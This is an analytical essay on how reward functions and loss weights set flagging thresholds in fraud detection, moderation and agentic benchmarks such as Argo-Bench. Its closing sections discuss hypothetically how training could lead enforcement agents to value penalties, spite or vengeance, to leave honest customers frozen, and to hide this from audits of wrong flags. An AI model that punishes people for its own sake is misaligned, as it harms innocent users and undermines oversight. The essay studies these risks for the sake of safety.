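Banks and cryptocurrency exchanges have to look for money laundering, and regulators can penalise them for missing it. Bhatt and Sharma (2026), in *Algorithmic Compliance and Regulatory Loss in Digital Assets*, write the enforcer's loss as

loss = C_FN × missed cases + C_FP × wrong flags.

One version weights a missed case 10 times as heavily as a wrong flag, and another 25 times. Under Elkan's formula, the thresholds for flagging are then a 9.1 and a 3.8 percent chance that a transaction is unlawful. At the higher weight, an exchange should flag a transaction even when it has a 96 percent chance of being lawful.

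Bhatt and Sharma say that these ratios are plausible illustrations, not estimates, since the true figures are rarely observable. Their loss covers regulatory penalties, damage to reputation, compliance costs and investigators' time. They mention disruption to legitimate users as one effect of a wrong flag but give it no separate term, so the ratios don't show how much of the single unit assigned to a wrong flag reflects harm to a user whose funds an exchange has frozen.

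Other recent work uses similar ratios. *Decision-Aware Trust Signal Alignment for SOC Alert Triage* (2026) weights a missed cyberattack at 10 times a false alarm, although a false alarm in that setting mostly wastes an analyst's time. *SecureBank* (2025), a proposed security design for banks, weights a missed fraud at 50 times a wrong flag. At its chosen threshold, the system made 34 wrong flags and missed 13 frauds in validation, for a total cost of 684, with all 34 wrong flags together counting for less than one missed fraud. *SecureBank* describes the weights as an experimental assumption, not an estimate of banking costs.

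Bhatt and Sharma's main finding is that a threshold becomes outdated even if the weights are right. They used 46,564 Bitcoin transactions with known labels, in which the illicit share fell from 14.3 percent in the early periods to 5.3 percent in the later ones. For each period, they trained a model on the previous ten, picked the threshold that minimized loss on that older data, and applied it to the new transactions. The average period's loss was about twice that of the best threshold chosen with hindsight. Updating the threshold more often did not close the gap.

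Elkan's threshold depends only on costs, so it should not move when crime becomes rarer, as long as the model's scores remain true probabilities. But a model trained when one in seven transactions was illicit may keep giving high scores when only one in nineteen is. Among the 1 percent of transactions with the highest scores, 82 percent were illicit when the researchers mixed old and new data at random, but only 43 percent were when they tested on later periods alone. An exchange could therefore assign a high cost to wrong flags and still flag many more honest users than it intended.

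### Argo-Bench: AI agents that decide whom to ban

The systems described so far produce a score, and someone chooses the threshold. An AI agent can do the whole job, from searching the records to closing the account. *Argo-Bench* (Tomitsuka, Raayatsanati and colleagues, 2026) tests how well agents do this and other business analysis in a simulated food delivery platform, set in New York City in 2024, with 81 million orders spread over 235 database tables. The simulator inserts both honest people who look guilty and the kinds of fraud that real platforms report, such as couriers who steal orders, groups of fake accounts that collect promotional discounts, and restaurants that conspire with regular customers over refunds.

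The agents can read the company's records and write their own code, but they can't see who is guilty. They act by filing decisions, for example to ban customers, couriers or merchants, or to freeze a restaurant's payouts. The simulator sets who is guilty and the grader has access to this information, so the labels don't depend on suspicion.

The grader prices most of these ban lists and freezes in dollars. Each correct ban costs a review, usually $2. Each guilty account that the agent misses costs the losses it goes on to cause. Each innocent account that the agent bans costs the review plus the margin (profit) that the platform would have earned from it. Accounts that are guilty of something other than the task's target usually cost half a review. The score is then

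100 × (1 − cost of the agent's list / cost of the cheaper simple policy),

where the simple policies are to ban nobody and to ban everybody. An agent that does no better than the cheaper of these scores zero.

So the harm of a wrong ban is on the cost side here, at least insofar as it affects the company. But the score cannot fall below zero, so an agent whose wrong bans have already brought its score to zero loses nothing more by banning another hundred innocent people. The grader does record the negative value separately.

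In one task, an agent has to find couriers who split the refunds on "never arrived" orders with regular customers. A partnership costs the platform about $140 in refunds, and banning an honest courier costs it a median of $384 in margin. With a $2 review, a ban pays only if the probability of guilt is above 386 / 524, or 74 percent. This happens to be almost the same threshold as for the benefits agency that counted its claimants' harm. The agent's prompt includes a warning that deactivating an honest courier destroys what the company earns from them. There are 243 guilty couriers and 32,228 innocent ones, 729 of whom deliver to a regular customer in a building with a package thief.

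The researchers tested 14 models available in September 2026. The table gives the seven best models' mean scores on all fraud tasks and their best scores on the refund partnerships.

| Model | All fraud tasks | Refund partnerships |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 66.1 | 99 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 62.5 | 99 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 48.0 | 49 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 47.6 | 9 |
| GPT-6 Sol | 35.4 | 28 |
| Kimi K3 | 33.6 | 9 |
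| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 33.4 | 9 |

An agent can score low by missing the guilty or by banning the innocent, so the averages don't show how often agents punished innocent people. The paper's appendices give counts for a few tasks, including one on which the agents did very badly. In that task, ten groups of restaurants and customers were faking missing-item refunds. Another 72 restaurants had the same refund pattern only because they had sloppy kitchens and loyal regulars. The researchers ran Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra 16 times on the two versions that covered every restaurant. In 11 of those runs, the agent froze payouts to all ten guilty groups and to between 50 and 71 of the innocent restaurants.

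The records contained evidence that would have cleared those restaurants. On one version, Opus at its highest effort setting found 98 suspicious restaurants, then checked how their customers behaved afterwards. At the 72 sloppy kitchens, customers had claimed on their second and third orders and then kept ordering without another claim. Opus left those restaurants alone, froze the other 26, which were all involved in fraud, and scored 88.9. One effort setting lower, it found the same 98 but froze them all without that check and scored 9.4. More effort did not always help. On the same version, GPT-6 Astra froze all ten guilty groups and no innocent restaurants at low and high effort, but not at medium or the highest. Each setting was run only once, so some of these differences may be luck. A flaw in the simulator also made the 98 restaurants unusually easy to find, so the task mainly tests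 whether an agent will separate the guilty from the innocent on a list of suspects.

In another task, the agent made the opposite mistake. It had to find 78 thieves among 308 couriers whom the platform's risk software had warned but never deactivated. One version of the prompt suggested using the software's past decisions as a guide. With that prompt, GPT-6 Astra, at high effort, treated couriers who had been warned and left active as honest, though more than half of such couriers in the earlier data were thieves. It banned one courier, who was not among the 78. With a shorter prompt that left out that guidance and the description of the scheme, it checked delivery locations and caught 40 of the thieves without banning anyone innocent.

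### Lost margin and a lost living

The $384 covers only the platform's loss, but a courier who loses the account also loses income. New York's minimum pay for delivery work rose to $19.56 an hour in April 2024. At that rate, a courier who works 20 hours a week and needs a month to find another job loses about $1,565 in wages. Adding that to the cost of a wrong ban raises the threshold from 74 to 93 percent.

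The benchmark sometimes lowers the price of a wrong ban to allow for appeals and reinstatements. In 18 of the 45 filings that it prices this way, a wrong ban destroys only half or a tenth of the margin. If the refund task counted only a tenth of the margin for couriers, its threshold would fall from 74 to 23 percent. That may be fair to a company that soon gets its courier back, but the courier has still lost shifts and may have missed a rent payment.

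An agent could score 100 on *Argo-Bench* while making decisions that are wrong once the courier's loss counts too. This is not a criticism of the benchmark as a test of business analysis, since a company's analyst would normally count the company's money. The profit-seeking firm in *Strategic Classification Has a Missing Lever* also leaves out the harm to the people it flags.

### Missed violations have victims too

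Raising the price of a wrong flag always lets some violations through. In the table of benefit claims, the agency that counts the harm to wrongly flagged people misses 600 frauds, twice as many as the agency that ignores it. Each of those frauds costs the public £800, which might have paid for somebody else's benefits. Other missed violations harm one person, such as a pensioner who loses her savings because her bank let a transfer to a swindler go through.

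An enforcer that counts only its own losses may also undercount these victims. *Automatically Dismantling Online Dating Fraud* (2019) describes a detector that catches about 93 percent of scammers' profiles, with a precision of 96 percent. It notes that a dating site risks losing customers if it removes real profiles, so the site may prefer to keep wrong flags low and rely on users' reports to catch the remaining scammers. Someone looking for a partner loses little if the software hides a few genuine strangers but could lose a great deal to a scammer, so a "better safe than sorry" attitude makes sense for them. A genuine user whose profile disappears might disagree with both the site and the person searching about how many wrong flags are acceptable.

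Counting everyone's losses can therefore lower a threshold. For the earlier claim, with £2,000 of harm and a £50 review, the threshold would fall from 73 to 29 percent if each missed fraud took £5,000 from a private victim instead of £800 from the agency. Most people just above the new threshold would be innocent, but flagging them would still be the less harmful choice.

The formula also ignores how fraudsters respond to the threshold, because it treats each case separately. Butler and colleagues expect fraudsters to probe the system for holes and then cluster just below the threshold, and they give orders near it extra weight when they update their model. If criminals have worked out a high threshold, it could let through far more fraud than past data suggests, while a low threshold may deter some people from trying.

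These are good reasons to put a high price on missed violations. They do not justify a price of zero on wrong flags, let alone a negative one, because the case for accepting harm to some innocent people depends on comparing that harm with the harm to victims. The conflict also shrinks if a wrong flag does less damage. Suppose the benefits agency kept paying people while a caseworker checked their claims, the check cleared the honest ones but caused each of them £50 of harm in worry and paperwork, and the agency still saved £800 on each fraud. The threshold would then be 12 percent. The agency would catch 700 frauds instead of 400, and the net benefit after review costs and harm would rise from £95,000 to £345,000.

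## Rewards used to train fraud-blocking and moderation models

Developers can also set how heavily each of the two mistakes counts when they train a model. In reinforcement learning, a program called an agent takes an action, receives a reward, and adjusts itself so that actions with higher rewards become more likely. To train an agent to block fraud, engineers can replay old payments whose outcomes they know. The agent blocks or passes each payment, and a short piece of code called the reward function calculates a numerical reward from the action and the outcome. After enough payments, the agent should block whenever blocking has a higher average reward than passing.

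Anyone with the reward function can use Elkan's formula to work out the threshold it implies. C_FP is the reward for passing an honest payment minus the reward for blocking it, and C_FN is the reward for blocking a fraud minus the reward for passing it. Suppose a right block earns 1, a wrong block and a missed fraud each lose 1, and passing an honest payment earns 0. The function looks even-handed, but C_FP is 1 while C_FN is 2, because blocking a fraud earns 1 instead of losing 1. The threshold is therefore one third.

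These implied thresholds describe an agent that has learned its reward perfectly from representative data. Real agents can end up some way off.

### A language model writes the reward

eBay screens each payment twice, once before the card issuer checks it and once after. Qu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *LLM-Enhanced Self-Evolving Reinforcement Learning*, trained an agent to decide at both steps whether to block. They state the business goal as the dollar value of the fraud it blocks minus the dollar value of the honest purchases it blocks. A dollar of either counts the same, so under this goal the agent should block a payment only if it is more likely to be fraudulent than honest.

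The team first wrote a reward function by hand:

reward = (1 − α) × fraud blocked − α × honest purchases blocked,

with both amounts in dollars. Here α is itself the threshold, because blocking pays exactly when the probability of fraud is above α.

They then used language models to search for a better reward function. In each of about 60 rounds, a model such as Mixtral-8x7B wrote around ten reward functions as code. The system trained a new agent on each function, measured the agent's precision, and sent the results back to the language model for the next round. The prompt included instructions to reduce both wrong blocks and missed frauds, but no figure for how much worse one was than the other.

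In the "few-shot" version, the prompt included reward functions written by people. For each dollar of a payment at the first screening, Mixtral's function gives 1 for a right block, −0.15 for a missed fraud and −0.006 for a wrong block (before a multiplier that doesn't affect the blocking threshold). Blocking an honest buyer's $100 purchase lowers the agent's reward by 0.6, while blocking a $100 fraud raises it by 100. Taken alone, this step favors blocking any payment with more than about a 0.5 percent chance of fraud (0.006 / 1.156). The second screening implies a threshold of about 0.2 percent. An agent that maximized this reward would block purchases that had a 99 percent chance of being honest.

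Mixtral wrote the "zero-shot" version without human examples. At the first screening, a correct block adds 1.2 to the reward, a missed fraud subtracts 0.5 and a wrong block subtracts 0.1. The function also divides by the size of the payment, so a $10 purchase counts as much as a $1,000 one. These rewards and penalties imply blocking a payment when the probability of fraud exceeds 0.1 / 1.8, or about 5.6 percent. That threshold is more than ten times that of the few-shot version but far below the 50 percent of the business goal.

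Both reward functions penalize wrong blocks, so both count some of the harm to flagged people. In eBay's function, a wrongly blocked dollar weighs 0.6 percent as much as a fraudulent one. Nobody at eBay seems to have chosen that weight. A language model generated it, and the search kept it because the resulting agent scored well.

### The recall target takes over

The low penalty did less damage than one might expect. After training, Qu and colleagues adjusted the score thresholds at both steps until each agent caught 80, 85 or 90 percent of the fraud by value, then compared the agents' precision, also by value.

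| Fraud caught | eBay's existing model | Hand-written reward | Zero-shot reward | Few-shot reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 66.6% | 69.7% | 72.7% | 73.4% |
| 85% | 58.8% | 64.2% | 69.6% | 70.7% |
| 90% | 51.3% | 55.7% | 57.4% | 58.0% |

The last two columns come from agents trained on Mixtral's rewards. They differ by about one point at most, although the two published functions imply thresholds that are far apart. Training mainly taught the agents to rank payments from least to most suspicious, and the researchers set the threshold afterwards.

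The recall target determines how many honest buyers the system blocks, but it includes no penalty for a wrong block. At a target of 90 percent, honest purchases make up $42 of every $100 the few-shot agent blocks. An operator might well choose a lower target after seeing that figure, but no one could tell from the reward function whether that had happened.

### The successor, and a line that changes the price

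In a November 2026 follow-up paper, *Dual-Stream LLM-Guided Reward Design for Reject-Inference-Aware Reinforcement Learning*, Qu, Wang and colleagues kept the two screenings and the search but added payments that an older system had already blocked. The training data included about 2.06 million labeled approved payments and 3.91 million unlabeled blocked ones, which had no labels because a blocked payment never produces a chargeback. The language model had to write one reward function for both approved and blocked payments.

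For labelled payments, the winning function gives +2 for a right block, −3 for a wrong block and −2 for a missed fraud. It multiplies each value by the payment's dollar amount and a sampling weight. The implied blocking threshold is 3/7, or 43 percent. This penalizes wrong blocks much more than in 2025 and is close to the business goal.

The function's last line, however, limits every reward to the range from −2 to 2. For any payment with a weight of 1 or more, a wrong block gets −2 instead of −3, while a right block still gets 2 and a missed fraud still gets −2. This lowers the threshold to 2 / 6, or 33 percent.

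The limit also removes most of the effect of a payment's size. At a sampling weight of 1, it reduces the penalty for wrongly blocking a $500 purchase from 1,500 to 2, the same as for a $5 purchase. Nearly every payment reaches the limit unless the sampling weights are very small. The code comments still describe this part of the reward as dollar-weighted and "precision-leaning".

The limit is there to help the training calculation, and Qu and colleagues disclose it. It is still a good reason to calculate rewards from the finished code, because someone who read only the values +2, −3 and −2 would overestimate the penalty for a wrong block.

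### A bonus for blocking early

The reward function has no labels for payments that the older system blocked, so it compares eBay's newest risk score, which runs from 0 to 1, with a threshold that depends on the kind of buyer. The threshold for an established buyer is 0.70. When the score is below the threshold, passing the payment earns a reward that grows with the distance, and blocking it loses points if the score is more than 0.20 below. When the score is above the threshold, blocking the payment earns the reward, and passing it loses points once the score is slightly above the threshold.

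At the first screening, the function multiplies these amounts by 1.8 and then adds 0.5 for every block. For an established buyer with a score of 0.60, passing earns 0.18 and blocking would earn nothing without the bonus, so the agent should let the payment through. The bonus raises the reward for blocking to 0.50, which is more than the reward for passing.

The point at which blocking starts to pay is easy to find. For a score *s* below 0.50, the two rewards at the first screening are

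block: 0.5 − 3.6 × (0.50 − *s*)

pass: 1.8 × (0.70 − *s*)

and they are equal at *s* = 0.47. An agent that passes the payment also expects a reward for passing it again at the second screening. If the score stays the same, that is worth another 0.70 − *s*, and the point rises to 0.52. The bonus lowers the bar by the same amount for every kind of buyer.

| Buyer | Bar in the code | With the bonus, first screening only | With the bonus, counting a second pass |
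|---|---|---|---|
| Unknown | 0.80 | 0.57 | 0.62 |
| Established | 0.70 | 0.47 | 0.52 |
| New account | 0.65 | 0.42 | 0.47 |
| Occasional | 0.60 | 0.37 | 0.42 |
| Long dormant | 0.50 | 0.27 | 0.32 |
| Guest checkout | 0.45 | 0.22 | 0.27 |

If the score is a true probability of fraud, roughly three in four guests just above the lowered threshold are honest. The threshold for dormant buyers is also odd, because the prompt described them as buyers the older system had blocked too often and called for caution, yet the language model gave them the second-lowest threshold. Fraud may be common in that group, since the model also had fraud rates for each kind of buyer, which eBay keeps confidential. The agent receives risk scores and the stage of the payment, so it can apply these separate thresholds only to the extent that scores differ between groups.

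The bonus seems to have come from a preference for blocking fraud early. eBay wants to stop fraud before it reaches the card issuer, partly to avoid penalties from issuers, and the prompt asked for more high-value fraud to be blocked at the first step. The language model turned this into a bonus for any early block, even when the buyer was honest. Subtracting 0.5 from late blocks would also have favoured early ones, without giving a block a higher reward than a pass.

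The bonus affects the doubtful cases in the middle of the score range, where the evidence is weakest. It doesn't make blocking everybody worthwhile, because blocking an established buyer with a score of zero gives a reward of -1.3, while passing the buyer gives 1.26.

### Better precision at the same recall

On payments from April to July 2026, the new agent had higher precision by value than eBay's production model at all three recall targets: 55.2 percent versus 47.1 at 80 percent recall, 46.4 versus 40.0 at 85, and 35.9 versus 29.9 at 90. It also beat an agent trained only on labelled payments by 2.4 to 4.7 points, although at 90 percent recall that agent did better in three of the four months. Higher precision at the same recall means fewer honest purchases blocked, so honest buyers may well be better off with the new agent despite the bonus.

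The recall target still affects honest customers more than the choice of agent does. For every $100 of fraud in the test data, the new agent blocks about $65 of honest purchases at 80 percent recall, $98 at 85 percent and $161 at 90 percent. Raising the target from 85 to 90 percent stops $5 more fraud and blocks $62 more of honest purchases. An operator who does this is in effect blocking extra payments that have about a 7 percent chance of being fraud, regardless of the penalty for a wrong block in the training reward.

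Qu and colleagues write that a false block harms a legitimate buyer, and that any deployment should include human review, a way to obtain redress, and monitoring for unequal effects on different groups of buyers. They also caution against treating the rewards for previously blocked payments as true labels. If the older system acted on information that the newest scores lack, the new agent could inherit its biases.

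### Rewards for matching the label

Language models can also do the flagging. The published rewards for training them mostly give credit for a correct verdict and penalize false positives and false negatives equally.

Lin, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning of Large Language Models for Interpretable Credit Card Fraud Detection*, trained three small models on orders from a Chinese payment company. The reward for a correct verdict was 2.5 times the reward for a correctly formatted answer. A model lost the same amount of reward for wrongly blocking an order as for missing a fraud, which implies that it should block an order when the probability of fraud is above 50 percent.

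But fraud made up 47 percent of the training orders and only 9.6 percent of the test orders. Evidence that makes fraud an even bet in the training data is much weaker evidence where fraud is rarer. At the test rate, the odds become

(480 / 4,520) × (2,586 / 2,314) = 0.119,

which is a probability of about 11 percent. (The first fraction is fraudulent over honest orders in the test data, and the second is honest over fraudulent orders in training.) Balancing the data therefore had much the same effect as making a missed fraud eight times as costly as a wrong block. Lin and colleagues had a sensible reason for doing it, since a model trained on mostly honest orders could earn a high reward by approving everything.

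They describe the costs of the two mistakes as symmetric, because wrong blocks reduce the merchant's revenue and missed frauds cost the bank money. This comparison omits harm to the shopper. Even so, training helped honest shoppers. The middle-sized model flagged 79 percent of honest orders before training and 10 percent afterwards, but the share of fraud it caught also fell, from 84 percent to 43 percent. Its precision after training was still only 31 percent.

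A reward can also depend on the model's record as a whole. Visbeek, Acar and den Hengst (2023), in *Explainable Fraud Detection with Deep Symbolic Classification*, used the F1 score, a common average of precision and recall that equals

2 × right flags / (all flags + all frauds).

Correctly passing someone adds nothing to F1, and a wrong flag lowers it only by increasing the denominator. A flag with probability *p* of being right adds 2*p* to the numerator on average and 1 to the denominator, so it raises the score when *p* is greater than half the current F1. To maximize F1, a system with a score of 0.9 should flag anyone whose probability of fraud is above 45 percent, and one with a score of 0.36, about what Lin's models reached, should flag anyone above 18 percent. The worse the system is at finding fraud, the lower this threshold becomes. Visbeek and her co-authors tried higher decision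 thresholds because precision in fraud detection is often low.

### Moderation at Meta and Kuaishou

Meta's researchers trained language models to decide whether posts and accounts break its rules. Liu, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Reinforcement Learning for Content Moderation with Large Language Models*, combined four rewards with equal weight:

- accuracy, for a final verdict that matches the label;
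- format, for an answer with the required structure;
- length, for reasoning within a target range of words;
- rubric, for reasoning that applies the policy correctly, as judged by another language model or by human annotations.

A wrong flag carries no separate penalty. The model loses the accuracy reward, as it does for a missed violation, and perhaps part of the rubric reward. If accuracy were the only reward, the threshold for flagging would be a 50 percent probability of a violation. Liu and colleagues also mention giving rarer labels more weight when adding up the rewards. If this weighting applied to the accuracy reward, the threshold would fall to the share of violations in the training data, for the same reason as in Lin's balanced set.

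As at eBay, Meta's team sets the operating threshold after training, to meet a target for precision, recall or cost. Several of its main results use recall at 90 percent precision, which is the share of violations the model catches when up to one flag in ten is wrong. This measure gives flagged people more protection than eBay's approach, which fixes the share of fraud caught and accepts however many wrong blocks result.

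A threshold set afterwards works only if the model's scores have a useful range. The moderation models tended to give probabilities close to 0 or 1, because their written reasoning had already settled the verdict before they gave it. On one task, recall at 90 percent precision was only 5 percent, but it rose to 59 percent when the researchers had the model give a first verdict, check specific points and then decide again.

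Good labels are also scarce. Meta's expert reviewers produce a few hundred a week. On one task, the team got slightly better results from 61 carefully chosen examples than from the full set of 677. Using fewer examples saves money, but each mistaken label has far more influence in a set of 61.

*BLM-Guard* (Yang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar reward that Kuaishou, a Chinese short-video company, uses to train a model that checks adverts. The model receives 1 for correctly naming both the area of the rules and the violation, 0.5 for the area alone, and 0 otherwise. It receives more for correct format and for reasoning that a second model, given the true label, approves. When the model wrongly flags an advertiser, it loses its reward but receives no further penalty.

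The half mark has the useful side effect of discouraging vague accusations, even though the reward doesn't count harm to the advertiser. Assume that correctly clearing a harmless advert earns the full 1. If the model can identify the area of the rules at stake but not the specific violation, flagging a real violation earns about half as much as a correct clearance, and the threshold for flagging rises from 50 towards 67 percent.

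On Kuaishou's own test set, precision rose from 88 to 92 percent with the reward for matching the rules, and to 98 percent when the team added the second model's judgment. It is less clear how many harmless adverts the model flags, because Yang and colleagues report that it recognised 78 percent of harmless adverts as harmless by one measure and 98.6 percent by another.

Developers can give wrong flags their own penalty in a training reward. *MedGuardBench* (2026), a benchmark for safety filters in medical AI, includes a reward that subtracts 1.0 for a missed unsafe case and 0.3 for each spurious flag. Those flags apply to text, so they are less serious than a blocked payment or a closed account, but the same few lines of code would work for either.

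### Explanations written to fit the verdict

People who appeal a flag and reviewers who check it may have to rely on the model's explanation. Training on the verdict alone can improve the verdicts but make the explanations worse.

When Liu and colleagues rewarded models only for matching the label, the models' explanations shrank from about 250 words to fewer than 50, and some contained almost nothing before the answer. The measured rate of factual errors also fell, but mostly because shorter explanations contained fewer claims. Models that had first learned from written examples kept a proper structure, but with this reward they produced plausible arguments for the labelled answer that the policy or the facts didn't support.

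Meta's remedy was to add length and rubric rewards to the accuracy and format rewards. With all four, one model's precision on one task rose from 43 to 54 percent and its recall from 58 to 71 percent. The uncertainty ranges overlap, so the size of the gain is doubtful, but the result suggests that developers can reduce both false positives and false negatives by rewarding better reasoning. The rubric reward depends on a judge that can also be wrong.

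Lin and colleagues found a similar problem in their largest model. They had another language model check its explanations for invented or mistaken facts, and the share that passed fell by 46.7 percentage points after training. In one example, the model treated an email address as suspicious because nobody had used it for earlier transactions, although the order data showed that it had first appeared 1,960 days earlier. It also inferred from a customer's name that she was too young for the age range registered to her phone. The two smaller models kept pass rates above 80 percent.

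A fraud analyst who read that explanation without opening the order would think there was real evidence against the customer. The reward did not penalize invented facts as long as the verdict matched the label.

### An early reward, and an agent that did not follow it

Researchers penalized wrong declines before language models were used for this work. *Application of Deep Reinforcement Learning to Payment Fraud*, by Vimal, Wadhwa and colleagues at Mastercard (2021), based its reward on what a card issuer earns. Declining a fraudulent payment earns the logarithm of the amount, and approving one loses the same. Approving an honest payment earns 2 percent of that figure, roughly the issuer's fee, and declining one loses 2 percent. Declining therefore has the higher expected reward when the probability of fraud is above 0.04 / 2.04, or about 2 percent.

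A second reward depends on the agent's recent record, and rises when it declines fewer honest payments and approves fewer frauds. One setting controls the balance between these two goals. As the researchers made the agent stricter on a set of online payments, precision fell from 48 to 35 percent and recall rose from 35 to 41 percent. They suggest that a bank could use this setting to match the agent to the level of risk it accepts.

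They also tested a simpler reward from earlier work, which adds 1 for a correct decision on a fraud and 0.1 for a correct decision on an honest payment, and subtracts the same amounts for wrong decisions. This reward favors declining a payment when the chance of fraud is above about 9 percent, so its agent should have declined fewer honest payments than the 2 percent agent. On the online payments, it declined $1.48 million in honest payments, about ten times the 2 percent agent's $146,000. On a second set of European card payments, it declined no honest payments.

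The reward for a good recent record may explain part of the gap on the online payments, but it can't explain why the simpler reward produced such different behaviour on the two datasets. Fraud was much rarer in the European data, and each agent went through its training payments only once, so some agents probably hadn't learned their rewards well. An implied threshold is therefore good evidence of what a developer rewarded, but weaker evidence of what the trained agent will do.

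### Who pays for a wrong flag in these rewards

The table compares what a wrong flag costs in each reward with what a right flag earns.

| Reward | Cost of a wrong flag | Implied threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Qu and colleagues, 2025, few-shot | 0.6% of what an equal right block earns | 0.5% |
| Qu and colleagues, 2025, zero-shot | 8% of what a right block earns | 5.6% |
| Qu and colleagues, 2026, labelled payments | as much as a right block earns, after the limit | 33% |
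| Qu and colleagues, 2026, payments already blocked | no label to check; any early block earns a bonus | bar drops by about 0.2 |
| Vimal and colleagues | 2% of what an equal right decline earns | 2% |
| Lin and colleagues | the reward for a correct verdict | 50% in training, about 11% in the test data |
| Liu and colleagues | the reward for a correct verdict | 50% on accuracy alone |
| Yang and colleagues | the reward for a correct verdict | 50% to 67% |

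eBay's rewards for labelled payments and Mastercard's reward subtract harm from wrong blocks, but they measure it by the purchase or the issuer's fee. Under the few-shot reward, blocking $40 of medicine costs the agent less than blocking a $900 television, even if the person who needed the medicine is much worse off.

The accuracy rewards don't account for harm to the people flagged. They penalize every wrong flag as an error of the same size, whether it hides a joke or closes an account that somebody's business depends on. They can still protect people better than a reward with a badly chosen penalty for that harm, since a flagging threshold of 50 percent is far stricter than one of 0.5 percent.

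Only eBay's bonus for early blocking rewards the block itself. It applies to payments whose true status is unknown, so the agent receives it whether the buyer is honest or a fraudster. The bonus is small, and the same function subtracts points for blocking buyers with low scores, so it is far from an objective that counts every block as a success.

If a model produces a score, an operator can correct for a badly chosen penalty on wrong bans after training by moving the threshold. An agent that closes accounts by itself may not produce a score, so the penalty used in its training matters much more.

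## Whether a trained model comes to value the penalty itself

An agent that closes accounts by itself may also learn goals that its reward didn't specify. Suppose a bank trains an agent to freeze accounts it suspects of fraud. As with the payment-blocking agent described earlier, the bank might not be able to tell from the agent's training record whether it aims to make correct decisions or simply to freeze accounts. An agent that freezes accounts in order to make the people it flags suffer could have the same record.

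Saying that an agent "aims at" or "wants" something here means that the goal predicts the agent's behavior in many situations, including new ones. It doesn't imply that the agent has feelings. The three agents behave differently once the bank gives them new options.

| New option | Wants correct decisions | Wants penalties | Wants suffering |
|---|---|---|---|
| A text message to the customer that stops the fraud equally well | Sends the message, or picks either | Freezes the account | Freezes the account |
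| Evidence that a frozen customer is honest | Unfreezes the account | Leaves it frozen | Leaves it frozen |
| A one-day or a thirty-day freeze, equally effective | Picks either | Picks either | Picks thirty days |
| Permission to freeze dormant accounts that nobody will miss | Leaves them alone | Freezes them | Leaves them alone |

An honest customer with a frozen account would at first see no difference between the second and third agents. The difference matters more when an agent can also choose how severe the penalty is.

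### Scores and agents

These distinctions make little sense for a small scoring classifier such as DWP's advances model, which doesn't choose between penalties or milder remedies. We can reasonably describe what DWP optimised it for, but saying that it "likes" refusing people wouldn't help anyone predict its next score.

An agent built on a language model is a better candidate for coming to value the penalty itself. It has learned from a huge amount of human writing about crime, guilt and punishment, and it chooses between actions, sometimes perhaps in situations its developers never tried. Training it on fraud also changes the same network that handles its other work, so a tendency to penalise could carry over from payments to other tasks, such as staff discipline.

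Language models that only classify fall in between. Martin and Roger (2026), in *How Useful Is Cross-Domain Generalization for Training LLM Monitors?*, trained models to answer a single question about a conversation, such as whether it was a cyber attack. Afterwards the models also flagged chemical harms and misinformation, which the question didn't cover. When asked instead whether the user was French, they still answered yes to the kind of harmful request they had seen in training, although they had handled such questions correctly before the training. Further training on general instructions largely removed both faults. Training on cyber harm also gave a model 75 percent of the benefit of direct training at spotting dangerous actions by AI agents.

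Martin and Roger's result is the closest available evidence on moderation training. No published experiment seems to have trained a model on moderation or fraud work and then tested whether it favours penalties elsewhere. Their result shows that a habit of flagging can outlast the question that justified it. But their model never decided what would happen to the user, so the result can't show whether the model favoured any outcome.

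### Spite, vengefulness and deterrence

The idea that training could produce an agent that values harm comes from research on conflict between AI systems. *Making AIs less likely to be spiteful* (Macé, DiGiovanni and Clifton, 2023) calls an agent spiteful if, at least under some conditions, it is "intrinsically motivated to frustrate other agents' preferences". "Intrinsically" means that the agent values the frustration for its own sake.

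Vengefulness is the kind of spite most relevant to enforcement. A vengeful agent values harm to people it judges to have wronged it or broken a norm, and those are the people an enforcer flags. A vengeful enforcer would release a flagged customer who turned out to be honest, so an audit of wrong flags might not reveal its vengefulness.

An agent that punishes to deter others and one that punishes out of vengeance might both ban a courier who steals orders. But if the courier has already left the country and nobody will hear of the ban, only the vengeful agent still has a reason to impose it. Macé and colleagues accept that AI systems should sometimes punish bad behaviour, but want them to do it for deterrence and not to harm the offender. They also say that researchers still need good tests to tell the two motives apart.

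The definition is about frustrated preferences, which needn't involve suffering. An agent that wanted Tom's housing claim to fail because Tom wanted it to succeed would be spiteful even if Tom had savings and hardly noticed the loss. An agent that just wants to freeze as many accounts as possible isn't spiteful, since freezing a dormant account would satisfy it just as well, but it could still harm as many people as a spiteful one.

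### How training could select for spite

Macé and colleagues describe four routes by which training might produce spite, and some fit enforcement much better than others.

On the first route, spite works as a commitment. If other players believe that an agent will fight no matter how much it loses, they may give in to it, so training could favour an agent that really does value the fight. A delivery platform might likewise lose fewer orders if thieves knew that its agent would spend $500 pursuing a $5 theft. But this works only if the thieves can learn about the agent's goals and respond to them during training. The fraud-blocking agents described earlier mostly learned from records of old payments, so fraudsters couldn't respond to them during that training. A company can also deter people by publishing its rules, regardless of what its agent values. This route would matter more for an agent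 trained over many rounds against simulated fraudsters who adapt.

Harm can also be a direct stand-in for reward. Macé and colleagues give the example of training that keeps whichever agent scores highest, where an agent can win by lowering the others' scores. That example doesn't apply to an enforcement agent, because the people it flags aren't its competitors and have no scores to lower. A reward for savings is a closer match. If an agent earns a point for every pound it withholds, its reward rises by exactly as much as the claimant's income falls, so nothing in the reward favours learning "the agency keeps more" over "the claimant gets less". A reward for each block is less likely to teach spite. The agent earns the same whether the block ruins somebody or goes unnoticed, so the simplest goal it could learn is to block.

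The third route is imitation. If people often retaliate when they gain nothing from it, a model trained to copy them may learn to value retaliation. Macé and colleagues cite a review of revenge research that found people set punishments more by the seriousness of the offence than by what would deter future harm, and take revenge even on people they won't meet again. A language model is trained on a great deal of writing by and about such people before anyone trains it on fraud. An enforcement agency's records are a less obvious source of vengefulness. Most of Michigan's false fraud findings came from fixed rules, its consultants complained that staff were too reluctant to punish, and a finding on file doesn't record whether the official who made it was angry, careful or in a hurry.

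Finally, a goal that served some purpose in training can lead to the wrong behavior outside it. Macé and colleagues imagine agents that learn to cooperate under the threat of an extreme punishment. Because everyone cooperates, no agent carries out the threat, so training never corrects its severity. Training could similarly leave flaws in an enforcement agent uncorrected if its cases included hardly any innocent people, or only one size of penalty. It might also be simpler for a network to learn "punish offenders" than to work out what each punishment would deter. This route has the most experimental evidence, although none of the experiments involved enforcement.

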